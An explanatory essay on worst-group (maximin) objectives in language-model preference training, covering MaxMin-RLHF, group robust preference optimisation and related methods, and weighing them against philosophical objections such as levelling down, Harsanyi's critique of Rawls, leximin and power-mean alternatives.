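# Objections to aligning AI with the worst-off group: levelling down, dominant groups and the choice of group boundaries

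## What is a worst-group objective, and why use one?

A worst-group objective is a training goal that scores a model by its result for the group it serves worst. It is an alternative to averaging, the standard procedure in preference training, which is usually the last stage of building a chat assistant. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind they chose. People disagree about which answer is better, so a developer who offers one model to everybody has to settle, openly or by default, how much each person's choices count.

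Worst-group objectives follow the maximin rule, which ranks outcomes only by the position of the worst-off. The rule is much older than machine learning, and two 2024 papers brought it into the preference training of language models.

### Preference training, step by step

The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the first of the two papers, describes it in three steps. Developers first train a general language model on good example answers to produce the reference policy. A "policy" here is a model seen as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability.

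In the second step, annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a number for how much people like it. The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(annotator prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

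Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-reward answer's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 points to about 88%. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 points to every answer's reward changes no prediction. Comparisons therefore determine the gaps between rewards but not the zero point, which is a problem only when comparing one group's reward with another's.

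In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the model π to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is a penalty for straying from the reference policy π_ref. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more, and β sets how heavily it counts. Developers want the penalty because a reward model is only an estimate, and a model trained only to maximize that estimate can end up producing text that scores well but reads badly. The problem has a known exact solution, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

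### What averaging does to a minority

All of this assumes one reward for everybody. Suppose instead (with invented numbers) that 80% of the comparisons come from a group that prefers a long answer to a short one 90% of the time, and 20% come from a group that prefers the long one only 20% of the time. In the pooled data, the long answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of the time. The reward model that best fits this data scores the long answer 1.15 points higher than the short one. A model fitted only to the majority would score it 2.20 points higher, and a model fitted only to the minority would score it 1.39 points lower. The pooled model therefore understates the majority's preference and has the wrong sign for the minority's.

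Chakraborty and colleagues proved that, in general, a single reward model fitted to pooled comparisons converges on the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. To measure the effect, they used OpenAI's GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, giving it different preference instructions for each of two groups of users. They varied the ratio of the groups in the training data and checked how often the reward model picked the answer each group's users had chosen.

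| Majority : minority | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Accuracy, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

At a ratio of 2:1, the reward model's accuracy for the minority is already slightly below the 0.5 that a coin toss would score, and most of the drop in accuracy has already happened. The total column gives both groups equal weight. Weighted by the groups' shares instead, accuracy is 0.689 at 10:1 and 0.686 at 1:1, so a developer who tested the reward model on the same mix of people that supplied the training data would see no problem. The users here are simulations that follow tidy instructions, and real annotators disagree less neatly, so the exact figures are unlikely to carry over, but the mechanism should because it follows from the arithmetic of pooling.

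The same paper includes a theorem labelled an impossibility result. It sets a lower limit on the gap between the model that ordinary preference training produces and the model that would suit a given group best. The limit rises as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences diverge from everyone else's. The label is a little too strong, because the theorem's standard of comparison is a model tailored to that one group. When groups want incompatible answers, any single shared model will fall short of that standard for some of them, whatever rule is used to train it.

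### MaxMin-RLHF

The remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose keeps the third step and changes what it maximises. With a separate reward model r_g for each group g, training looks for the policy π that maximises

min over groups g of [expected r_g] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

They take the rule from Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, a standard work in social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Under Sen's egalitarian rule, a society should make its worst-off individual as well off as possible. The training objective replaces individuals with groups and represents each group by one reward model, so a badly served person inside a well-served group makes no difference to the result.

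The first of the algorithm's two parts finds the groups, because preference datasets often lack labels that say who belongs together. It uses expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting several models to data when nobody knows which data belongs to which model. The developer picks a number of clusters and starts with that many reward models. For each annotator, the algorithm computes how probable each reward model makes that person's whole record of choices, and assigns the person to the model with the highest probability. It then refits each reward model on the people assigned to it, reassigns everybody, and repeats these steps until the assignments stop changing. The result is a partition, which places each annotator in exactly one group, and a reward model for each group. In a test with 60 simulated users drawn evenly from two groups, every user was in the right cluster after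 the fourth round. The researchers knew there were two groups and set the number of clusters to match. With real people, the developer has to choose the number, and the outcome can depend on that choice.

The second part trains the policy. At each round the algorithm

1. estimates the expected reward of the current model for every group,
2. picks the group with the lowest figure,
3. updates the model to raise that group's reward, minus the KL penalty, with proximal policy optimisation (a standard reinforcement-learning method),
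4. and starts again.

As the lowest group's position improves, another group may drop to the bottom, and the next update works for that one.

In a small trial with GPT-2, an old, small language model, 80% of the simulated feedback favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long-winded text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. This is close to the easiest case for the rule, because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so a short, positive review could satisfy both. MaxMin-RLHF also reportedly improved win rates for the minority in a larger trial with a seven-billion-parameter model.

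### The same rule as a game over weights

The minimum over groups can also take the form of a game, and several later algorithms depend on this. Imagine an opponent who looks at the model's expected reward for each group and then chooses weights λ_g, none negative and all summing to one, to make the weighted average as low as possible. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the lowest group, and the weighted average then equals the minimum. So maximising the minimum amounts to playing against this opponent:

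max over π, min over λ of Σ λ_g × [expected r_g] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) shows that reversing the order of play does not change the value, because the expression is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side gains by changing only its own move.

In a toy example without the KL penalty, a question has a blunt answer and a gentle one. Group 1 gets a reward of 1 from the blunt answer and 0 from the gentle one, while group 2 gets 0 and 0.5 respectively. If group 1 makes up 80% of the annotators, a model trained on the average reward always answers bluntly, and group 2 gets nothing. The maximin model answers bluntly a third of the time, which gives each group an expected reward of one third. The opponent's weights end up at one third on group 1 and two thirds on group 2.

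Those weights don't depend on population share, and would be the same whether group 2 made up 1% of the annotators or 90%. Group 2 gets the larger weight because it is harder to please. At its solution, a worst-group objective is therefore still equivalent to a weighted average, with weights that depend on the rewards and the available answers.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

The second paper of 2024 reaches a similar objective by another road. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without a reward model. (They shorten the method's name to GRPO, initials it shares with group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm.)

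Their starting point is direct preference optimisation, a method that turns the exact solution of the third training step around. If the best policy multiplies reference probabilities by exp(reward/β), one can read the reward back from the policy: it equals β times the logarithm of π/π_ref, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward model, and training becomes a matter of making the annotators' choices probable. For one comparison with winner w and loser l, the loss is

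−log σ( β × [ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A group's loss is the average over its comparisons. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the data. Ramesh and colleagues minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest.

This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Yonatan Oren and colleagues used it in 2019 to pre-train language models over many topics, and Shiori Sagawa and colleagues studied it the same year on vision problems. Developers often do not know what mix of groups a model will be used on, and group DRO was originally meant to address this problem, which has little to do with fairness. A model's highest group loss is also the highest average loss it can have on any mix of those groups, so keeping it low guarantees a low average loss on every mix.

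In each round of the weighting game, the algorithm draws a comparison and multiplies the weight of the group it came from by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, with a correction for the group's size. It then rescales all the weights to sum to one and updates the language model with a step proportional to the group's new weight. A group whose losses stay high therefore has more and more influence on the training.

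This method has no reward model, but a bigger difference from MaxMin-RLHF is that it puts the group's label in the prompt. A single trained model can then give a Nigerian and a Japanese user different answers to the same question, whereas in MaxMin-RLHF one distribution of answers has to serve everybody. Ramesh and colleagues prove that if the rewards are known and the model sees the label, maximising the lowest group's penalised reward has the same solution as maximising the average, because the model can give each group what suits it without making another group worse off. A worst-group rule therefore makes a difference only while the model is still learning what each group wants, because some groups supply less data and some have preferences that are harder to learn.

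The main test used GlobalOpinionQA, a survey dataset that records how people in many countries answered 2,554 multiple-choice questions. The researchers took the data for Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan and fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They treated each country's most popular option as the winner and a random other option as the loser, so only the most common answers represented each country. Averaged over five runs, group weighting lowered the worst group's loss and raised its accuracy compared with the same training without it. The two groups that needed the help were the ones whose preferences the starting model already predicted worst. If the groups are numbered in the order the countries are listed, these were Egypt and Japan, which would mean that a group can be badly served without being small, since Japan supplied the most data of the five.

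The paper reports that the method offers no significant advantage over ordinary training when the data is balanced and the groups are similar in difficulty. It also warns that minimax methods often improve results for the worst group while worsening the average or the results for the best group.

### High loss and low reward

The two papers define "the worst-served group" differently. In MaxMin-RLHF, it is the group with the lowest reward, roughly the one that likes the model's answers least. For Ramesh and colleagues, it is the group with the highest loss, the one whose choices the model predicts worst. These will often be the same people, but they need not be.

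If a group's members split evenly between two answers, whether from indifference or disagreement, no model can push the average loss on that comparison below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. For a group whose members choose the same way nine times in ten, the minimum is 0.33. A rule that follows the highest loss will keep trying to reduce the first group's loss when there is nothing more to learn about it, even though its members may be content. Conversely, a model can have low loss for a group because it ranks two poor answers correctly, yet write a third that the group dislikes.

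Loss has the practical advantage of being in the same unit for every group, while a Bradley-Terry reward has no fixed zero. Wang and colleagues point out that if one reward model gives every answer a lower raw reward than the others do, it largely determines the maximin policy by itself, so they rescale the rewards before taking the minimum.

### What later work builds on these papers

By 2025 MaxMin-RLHF had become the usual baseline for fairness between groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) calls it the "de-facto framework" and keeps its objective, but changes how the rewards are learned. All groups share one set of learned features, so a group with little data can benefit from the other groups' data. Wang and colleagues prove that, for rescaled rewards, the maximin policy is a weighted product of models each trained for one group. Those models can therefore be trained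 separately before searching for the weights, which avoids most of the reinforcement learning. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) solves the maximin game during use, finding the weights at each step as the model writes its answer. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies robust optimisation to shifts in preferences between training and use, with no named groups.

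The newest work aims for more than a good minimum. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) starts from the fact that assistants with user accounts have some information about whom they are answering. Its algorithm gives a guarantee to every group at once, measured against the best fixed mix of answers for that group, and people can belong to several groups. In a test on human ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's best fixed mix was worth on average 1.08 times what the group actually got, compared with 1.28 times under a method that ignores groups. Such an approach avoids part of the conflict between groups, but only if the system may give different people different answers.

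### The case for the rule

The best reason to consider a worst-group objective is that averaging isn't neutral either. It weights each group by its share of the feedback, which depends on whom a company hired to annotate. A group that makes up a tenth of the annotators may be half of the users in some country. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared the opinions expressed by language models with those of 60 US demographic groups and found substantial misalignment, which Chakraborty and colleagues cite as a motive for their method. A developer could correct the weights by hand, but would then have to defend each one. Maximin doesn't require the developer to choose weights, and it gives a floor that holds for every group in the partition, and so for any mix of them.

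A second argument is that maximising average utility can neglect some groups unnecessarily. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that when a limited budget for collecting feedback is spent this way, some groups' basic requirements can go unmet even though the budget could have met everyone's. However, the paper's remedy is to choose suitable weights on people's welfare, so the result supports protecting groups more than it supports maximin in particular.

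There are many rules in between. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, describe a family of them that follows from a few natural axioms of social choice theory. Each rule combines the rewards r_i, with weights α_i that sum to one, as

(Σ α_i × r_i^p)^(1/p), with p no greater than 1

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low rewards count for more, and at minus infinity only the lowest one counts, which is maximin. Suppose one model gives two equally weighted groups rewards of 9 and 2, and another gives them 6 and 4. The first model has the higher average, 5.5 to 5, but the second scores higher at p = −1, 4.8 to 3.3, and under maximin, 4 to 2. Someone who wants the worse-off group to count for more can use p = −1, where gains to the better-off group still count, unlike under maximin.

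## Does maximising the minimum level people down?

Egalitarian policies have long been accused of levelling people down, which means making some people worse off while making nobody better off. Maximin invites a similar complaint because it gives no weight to gains for better-off groups. It never favours levelling down in this sense, but it has a related, less serious fault, since it gives a developer no reason to pursue those gains even when they would not harm the worst-off group.

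### Parfit's objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the Levelling Down Objection in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). He directed it at the view that inequality in people's welfare is bad in itself, apart from its effects. If that view is true, removing an inequality must be an improvement in one way, however it happens. Suppose that half of a population is blind and the other half then loses its sight. The inequality has gone, but the sighted have suffered a terrible loss and the blind have gained nothing. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to accept that the new situation is better in one respect.

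Hardly any egalitarian thinks that blinding people for the sake of equality would be better overall. Most of them value welfare as well as equality, and can say that the loss of sight far outweighs the gain in equality. Pointing out that blinding people would be wrong therefore doesn't refute them. The objection has to be that levelling down is not better in any respect. Parfit separates Strong Egalitarians, who think inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when it is worse for nobody, from Moderates, who think that in such cases the extra benefits always outweigh the inequality. He thought the objection had great force against both but was not decisive.

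Parfit also described a view that avoids the levelling down objection. On the Priority View, which most philosophers now call prioritarianism, a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, whatever others have. Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude, which would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Prioritarians likewise consider how low a person's level is and ignore its distance from anybody else's, so on their view taking something away from the better-off improves nothing.

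### Four rules and three outcomes

Suppose a developer can choose between three models. The first gives two groups rewards of 5 and 5, the second 5 and 9, and the third 4 and 4. The numbers are invented and use the same scale for both groups.

| Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Strict equality (the smaller gap wins) | (5,5) and (4,4) tie, both above (5,9) |
| Maximin | (5,5) and (5,9) tie, both above (4,4) |
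| Leximin (maximin, with ties broken by the second worst-off, then the third, and so on) | (5,9), then (5,5), then (4,4) |
| Prioritarianism (here, the sum of the square roots) | (5,9), then (5,5), then (4,4) |

The square root is only one way to make benefits count for less at higher levels. It gives totals of 5.24, 4.47 and 4.00.

The levelling-down objection applies in full to strict equality, which ranks (4,4) above (5,9) although both groups do worse under (4,4). It also ranks (4,4) and (5,5) equally. Maximin never prefers an outcome in which no group gains, because the lowest reward can't rise unless some group gains. But it ranks (5,5) and (5,9) equally.

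Economists describe the difference with two conditions. Weak Pareto requires a rule to rank one outcome above another if everybody is better off in the first. Strong Pareto requires the same if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. Maximin satisfies the weak condition because the lowest reward rises whenever all rewards do. It fails the strong one because (5,9) is better for the second group and no worse for the first, yet the two outcomes tie. Maximin therefore permits an outcome that leaves one group worse off and benefits nobody, but never prefers it.

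The best-known theory built on this idea, John Rawls's difference principle, has the same ambiguity. Under this principle, from *A Theory of Justice*, a society should arrange its inequalities to the greatest benefit of its worst-off group. Parfit found that Rawls gave three answers to the choice between (5,5) and (5,9). In one passage Rawls prefers the equal outcome, in a diagram he treats the two as equally good, and elsewhere he says that his principle is compatible with efficiency, which makes the unequal outcome better. Parfit takes the last to be Rawls's real view. Rawls imagines people choosing principles without knowing what position they will occupy, and they would want the extra 4 points to exist in case they were the ones who got them.

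The inconsistency mattered little in practice, because Rawls assumed that the levels of different groups are "close-knit", so any change in one group's level changes the others'. If that holds, nobody faces a choice between (5,5) and (5,9).

### How the waste happens in training

The levels of groups that use a language model are not close-knit. People ask about thousands of subjects, and on many of them the worst-served group will be indifferent between two answers while another group strongly prefers one.

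In a simple example, a model chooses between two answers to a single question. Group 1 gets a reward of 5 from either answer, while group 2 gets 5 from the first and 9 from the second. The reference policy gives the first answer 70% of the time. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the lowest group's expected reward minus a KL penalty weighted by β. The lowest expected reward is 5 whatever the model does, so only the penalty affects training, and it is smallest if the model doesn't change. The trained model therefore keeps its 70:30 split, and group 2 gets an expected reward of 6.2 when it could have had 9 without reducing group 1's reward. Moving entirely to the second answer would lower the objective by 1.2β. Training on the average reward, with β at 1 and groups of equal size, would have raised the second answer's share from 30% to 76%.

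So the penalty breaks the tie in favour of whatever the reference policy already did. Group 2 is no worse off than before preference training, but it misses an improvement that averaging would have given it. Such missed improvements can be largest when no model can satisfy the lowest group, since the other groups' rewards may then never enter the objective.

Ramesh and colleagues proved that if the model is given each user's group label, the model with the best average also has the best minimum, but other models may have the same minimum. Once the lowest group has the best answers available to it, any model that keeps the other groups above that level is optimal under maximin alone, even if it gives those groups worse answers than it could.

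### When an objective does level down

A developer who worries about inequality might train on the average reward minus λ times the gap between the two groups. If the better-off group loses 1 point, the average falls by half a point and the gap shrinks by 1. The score then rises only if λ is above ½, in which case the objective rewards levelling down.

When λ is exactly ½, the score doesn't change, because the average of two numbers minus half the gap between them is the lower number. For (5,9), that is 7 − 2 = 5. With two groups, maximin is therefore the boundary between gap penalties that reward levelling down and those that discourage it. In Parfit's terms, a developer who sets λ above ½ is a Strong Egalitarian, and one who sets it between 0 and ½ is a Moderate.

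The more people there are, the less weight someone who values both welfare and equality can give to inequality without endorsing levelling down. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that on one way of measuring inequality, the objection leaves it with minimal weight even for people who also value welfare. Suppose one person is better off than 100 others who are all at the same level, and the badness of inequality is the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people. Taking 1 unit from the best-off person lowers total welfare by 1 and the sum of the gaps by 100, so giving inequality more than 1/100 of the weight given to welfare would recommend it. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* also argues that the standard pluralist reply is inadequate, because one cannot consistently combine it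 with a ban on levelling down, a non-trivial importance for inequality and the most plausible measures of how bad inequality is.

### Strict egalitarianism by default

The levelling-down objection applies fully to parity constraints, which require equal results for different groups. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that most researchers in fair machine learning had taken this approach unintentionally. They measured unfairness as a gap between demographic groups, for example in error rates, so their corrections could aim only to close that gap. The paper calls this "strict egalitarianism by default".

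Its main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer. The system has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, so it flags a smaller share of the Black patients who will develop cancer. The developers can start by changing the least certain low-risk predictions for Black patients to high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more unnecessary scans. They stop when the loss of accuracy becomes unacceptable, before the gap has fully closed. To close it, they would have to change some white patients' predictions from high risk to low risk, which would miss cancers in white patients without catching any more in Black patients.

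Algorithms take this step because developers usually ask for the most accurate classifier that has equal rates. Changing an uncertain prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups have uncertain predictions, so raising one group's rate and lowering the other's makes the rates equal with the least loss of accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues that this strategy is optimal if the classifier's confidence scores are accurate for every group.

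They also ran the introductory example from FairLearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on the UCI Adult dataset, allowing deeper decision trees so that the models could distinguish the groups. They ran it once for each of three fairness measures: equal rates of positive decisions, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates. Each time, the lower group's rate improved and the higher group's rate got worse. The rate got worse for men on the first two measures and for women on the third. An example from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit had the same pattern.

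These runs don't prove levelling down, as the paper concedes, because the losses may have been necessary for the other group's gains. The clearest evidence of levelling down it cites is a computer vision study by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues. Most of the fairness methods they tested narrowed the gap in recall by lowering average recall for every group, as in the move from (5,9) to (4,4).

That central charge does not apply to worst-group training. Maximising the lowest group's recall would give the cancer system's developers no reason to take the second step, and a model that did worse for every group would score lower. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention maximin among the positions that reject levelling down. Their remedy is to require a minimum acceptable rate for each group, which resembles maximin's floor except that somebody has to set it in advance. Making other groups worse off so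 that the lowest group can gain is not levelling down either, even if the losses are large and the gain is small, because somebody benefits.

Their criticism of how researchers report results does apply here. When a paper reports only the gap between two groups, readers can't tell who lost and who gained. Reporting only the worst group's reward has a similar defect, since (5,5) and (5,9) look identical. Readers need every group's reward before and after training.

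None of the computer-vision methods that Zietlow and colleagues examined had measured its error rates on data held out from training. A large model can fit its training data almost perfectly, and its training errors then reveal little about which groups it will serve badly. Because group DRO sets its weights by training loss, it can give the most weight to the wrong group, and the resulting model might be worse for everybody. This would be a failure to optimise the objective, which the developer could detect only by computing the objective on fresh data.

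### Is levelling down bad in every respect?

Some philosophers reject the levelling down objection itself, which might seem to excuse maximin's failure to satisfy strong Pareto too. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Larry Temkin traces the objection's appeal to a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody in any respect. The Slogan also supports strong Pareto, and Temkin notes that critics use it against Rawls's difference principle for failing to permit gains to the better-off that do not benefit the worse-off.

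Temkin's main counterexample is about desert. In one afterlife, saints fare well and sinners fare badly, in proportion to how they lived. In another, nobody fares worse than in the first, but mass murderers fare better than the saints. Many people would say the second is worse in terms of justice, even though it is worse for nobody. The philosopher and economist John Broome replies that it is worse for the saints, because suffering an injustice is bad for you. Temkin answers that the saints might know nothing about the sinners, or might even be glad for them. He then imagines an afterlife with only sinners, who enjoy a reward fit for saints. He still sees an injustice, and it can hardly be bad for the sinners. Broome sees no injustice in this case, because he thinks retributive justice depends only on how people fare relative to each other. Temkin thinks it also depends on what each person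 deserves regardless of how others fare, as in the common belief that a punishment should fit the crime.

Temkin accepts that a world where everybody is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, though he thinks it would be monstrous to bring it about. "Equality is not all that matters," he writes. "But it matters some." Doran (2001), in *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism*, replies that the objection is best understood as resting on a different principle from the Slogan, so it could hold even if the Slogan is false.

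Even if Temkin is right, his argument gives maximin little support. On his view, one has to weigh the extra inequality in (5,9) against the extra welfare, and the answer could depend on the amounts. Maximin ranks (5,5) equal to (5,6), (5,9) and (5,900). Weighing would give this result only if the inequality and the gain cancelled exactly every time, as they do when λ is exactly ½, and Temkin's argument gives no reason to choose that weight.

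*Giving Up Levelling Down* (Campbell Brown, 2003) questions the phrase "better in this or that respect", on which the objection depends. *Prioritarianism* (Weber, 2014) gives a simplified version of Brown's analysis, in which A is better than B in some respect if A would be better overall if their difference in that respect were the only relevant one. By this test, prioritarians must also accept that levelling down is better in one respect. The outcomes (7,7) and (5,9) have the same total but differ in how equal they are, and a prioritarian ranking by the sum of square roots puts (7,7) higher, 5.29 to 5.24. Equality is therefore a respect in which one outcome can be better than another for prioritarians, and levelling (5,9) down to (5,5) is an improvement in that respect. The same would follow for maximin, which also ranks (7,7) above (5,9).

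Weber replies that prioritarians attach no value to equality as such, so the levelled-down outcome is not better in their terms. He points out that the outcome may also contain a higher percentage of people who like scrambled eggs, and that this is not a problem for their view either. Weber seems right about what prioritarians value, but Brown has still shown that "better in one respect" needs a definition before the objection can rely on it.

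The dispute matters for moral theory. Parfit (2012) argued that egalitarians cannot escape the objection by talking only about what is better all things considered, because a theory can also be wrong about which facts make outcomes better. Choosing a training objective is less demanding, because gradient descent follows only an overall score, not the separate respects in which an outcome is better or worse. The relevant question is whether that score can rise when some group loses and none gains, which is possible with a parity constraint but not with the minimum alone.

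### Leximin and cheaper repairs

Leximin satisfies strong Pareto. If two models give the lowest group the same reward, leximin compares the rewards of the second-lowest group, so (5,9) beats (5,5). But the leximin model is hard to find.

The usual procedure for leximin starts by maximising the lowest reward. The developer then works out which groups cannot rise above that level without pushing another group below it, fixes a floor for them, and maximises the lowest reward among the rest. The developer repeats this until every group is settled, which can take ten rounds with ten groups. If the model is a choice of probabilities over a short list of answers, with no KL penalty, each round is a linear programme that a computer can solve exactly. With a language model, each round is a training run with constraints on all the groups already settled. Training stops short of the true optimum, so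 the developer cannot be certain whether a group is stuck or the model needs more training. The developer cannot merge the rounds into one score, because no function that assigns each outcome a single number can reproduce leximin's ranking of every possible outcome.

Even a developer who did all this would often get the maximin result, because leximin considers the other groups only when two options tie exactly for the lowest group. The rewards are estimates, and two estimates are almost never identical. Suppose the true outcomes are (5,5) and (5,9), and the estimates are (5.00, 5.00) and (4.98, 9.00). Leximin picks the first, so group 2 loses 4 points because of an error of 0.02 in group 1's estimate.

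The natural response is to treat small differences as ties, but this can produce a cycle if the developer compares models in pairs. Suppose differences below 0.05 count as ties, and three models have estimated rewards for two groups of (5.00, 5), (4.96, 7) and (4.92, 9). The second model beats the first because their lowest rewards tie and its higher reward is greater. The third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third, because 5.00 and 4.92 are too far apart to tie. A developer can avoid the cycle by first finding the best achievable minimum and then choosing, among all models within 0.05 of it, the one that does most for the next group, which here is the second model.

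Mixing in a little of the average is simpler. With a score of 90% of the minimum plus 10% of the average, (5,5) gets 5.0, (5,9) gets 5.2 and (4,4) gets 4.0. This satisfies strong Pareto and needs only one training run. As long as the same group stays worst-off, maximising this score would take a point from it only if the other group gained more than 19. The power rule that Xiong and Singh describe has a similar effect at p = −10, where (5,9) scores 5.36 against 5.00 for (5,5). Unlike the mixture, though, it requires positive rewards, and its results change if a constant is added to all of them.

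The mixture prevents more waste when the KL penalty is weaker. In the earlier example with two answers, group 2's preferred answer had a share of 30% under maximin. With 10% of the average in the score, that share rises to only 34% if β is 1, but to 76% if β is 0.1.

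## How much do other groups give up?

Maximin never ranks levelling down as an improvement, but it allows almost any loss to other groups if the worst-off group gains something. The gain can be tiny and the number of people who lose can be very large, provided none of them ends up below the new minimum.

Suppose that, on a shared reward scale, 99% of people get 9 and 1% get 4.9 under model X, while everybody gets 5 under model Y. Maximin picks Y because its lowest reward is higher, although the average falls from 8.96 to 5. Out of every 100 people, 99 lose 4 points each so that one can gain 0.1. Choosing Y violates neither Pareto condition, since the worst-off 1% are better off under Y.

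### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's reply

The economist John Harsanyi pressed this objection against Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover with the drug. The other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with it. Harsanyi thought the difference principle favours the cancer patient, who is worse off, but that most people would treat the patient with more to gain.

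Harsanyi also thought maximin was a bad rule for individual choices. Someone who followed it would take a dull, badly paid job at home over an interesting, well-paid one in another city, because the flight carries a small risk of death. This matters because Rawls and Harsanyi both ask what people would choose if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anybody and maximise their expected utility, which here equals average utility. To someone choosing this way, X is a 99% chance of 9 and a 1% chance of 4.9, and Y is a certain 5.

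Harsanyi's older argument for adding up utilities is a theorem from 1955. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* to justify scoring a model by a weighted sum. By this theorem, society's preferences must take the form of such a sum if they satisfy the axioms of expected utility and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Maximin training violates the first condition. In the earlier toy example, the maximin model mixed the blunt and gentle answers because either one alone gave one group nothing. Maximin therefore ranks a lottery above both of its possible outcomes, which the expected-utility axioms don't allow. The economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi on this point in 1967, arguing that if only one of two people can have something, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to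 one of them. This is a reason to doubt the theorem's premises, but it doesn't support maximin in particular, since the coin toss is also better under many other rules that take fairness into account.

Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor general rule for choice under uncertainty. He made an exception for choosing a whole society's principles, because the people choosing have no basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and would risk outcomes they could hardly accept if they used another rule. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) he added that the criterion is for a society's basic institutions, not for small-scale decisions such as a doctor's choice between patients. Maximin can let a trivial gain at the bottom outweigh an enormous loss at the top. *A Theory of Justice* treats such cases as abstract possibilities that the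 principle isn't meant to cover, because gains and losses would not be so lopsided in a just society. Harsanyi found it implausible that basic moral principles should depend on the scale of the problem.

Whatever its merits for constitutions, Rawls's reply gives little support to maximin as a training objective. A developer knows at least roughly how many people belong to each group. Gains above the minimum are worth having, and a low reward often means only that an answer was longer or more formal than somebody wanted. Cases like X and Y aren't far-fetched either, because the rewards of groups that use a language model are not close-knit. The reply is stronger when the worst-served group gets something unacceptable, such as dangerous medical advice in a language that few annotators speak.

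### Between the average and the minimum

Someone who rejects Y doesn't have to maximise the average. The power rule that Xiong and Singh describe, which economists call a power mean, covers the whole range between the two. With each person counted equally, its score for X is

(0.99 × 9^p + 0.01 × 4.9^p)^(1/p)

and its score for Y is always 5.

| Exponent p | Score for X | Value of a small gain at 4.9, relative to the same gain at 9 |
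|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 8.96 | 1 |
| −1 | 8.93 | 3.4 |
| −10 | 7.61 | about 800 |
| −50 | 5.37 | about 3 × 10^13 |
| −228 | just under 5 | more than 10^60 |

The last column is (9/4.9)^(1−p), found by differentiating the sum inside the brackets. At p = −10, a small gain for someone in the minority counts for about 800 times as much as the same gain for someone in the majority, and X still wins easily. Y wins only when p is below about −228. At such exponents the majority's term is negligible, so the score for X is roughly 4.9 × 100^(1/|p|), which drops below 5 once |p| exceeds ln 100 / ln(5/4.9). A rule can therefore show strong concern for the worst-off without being maximin or close to it.

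The threshold of −228 depends on how the groups are weighted and where zero falls on the reward scale. If the minority were half the population, or if the developer gave both groups equal weight whatever their size, the threshold would be about −34. Adding 10 points to every reward would move it to about −688. Such a shift doesn't affect the mixture of minimum and average from the previous section, which picks X as soon as the average makes up more than 2.5% of the score.

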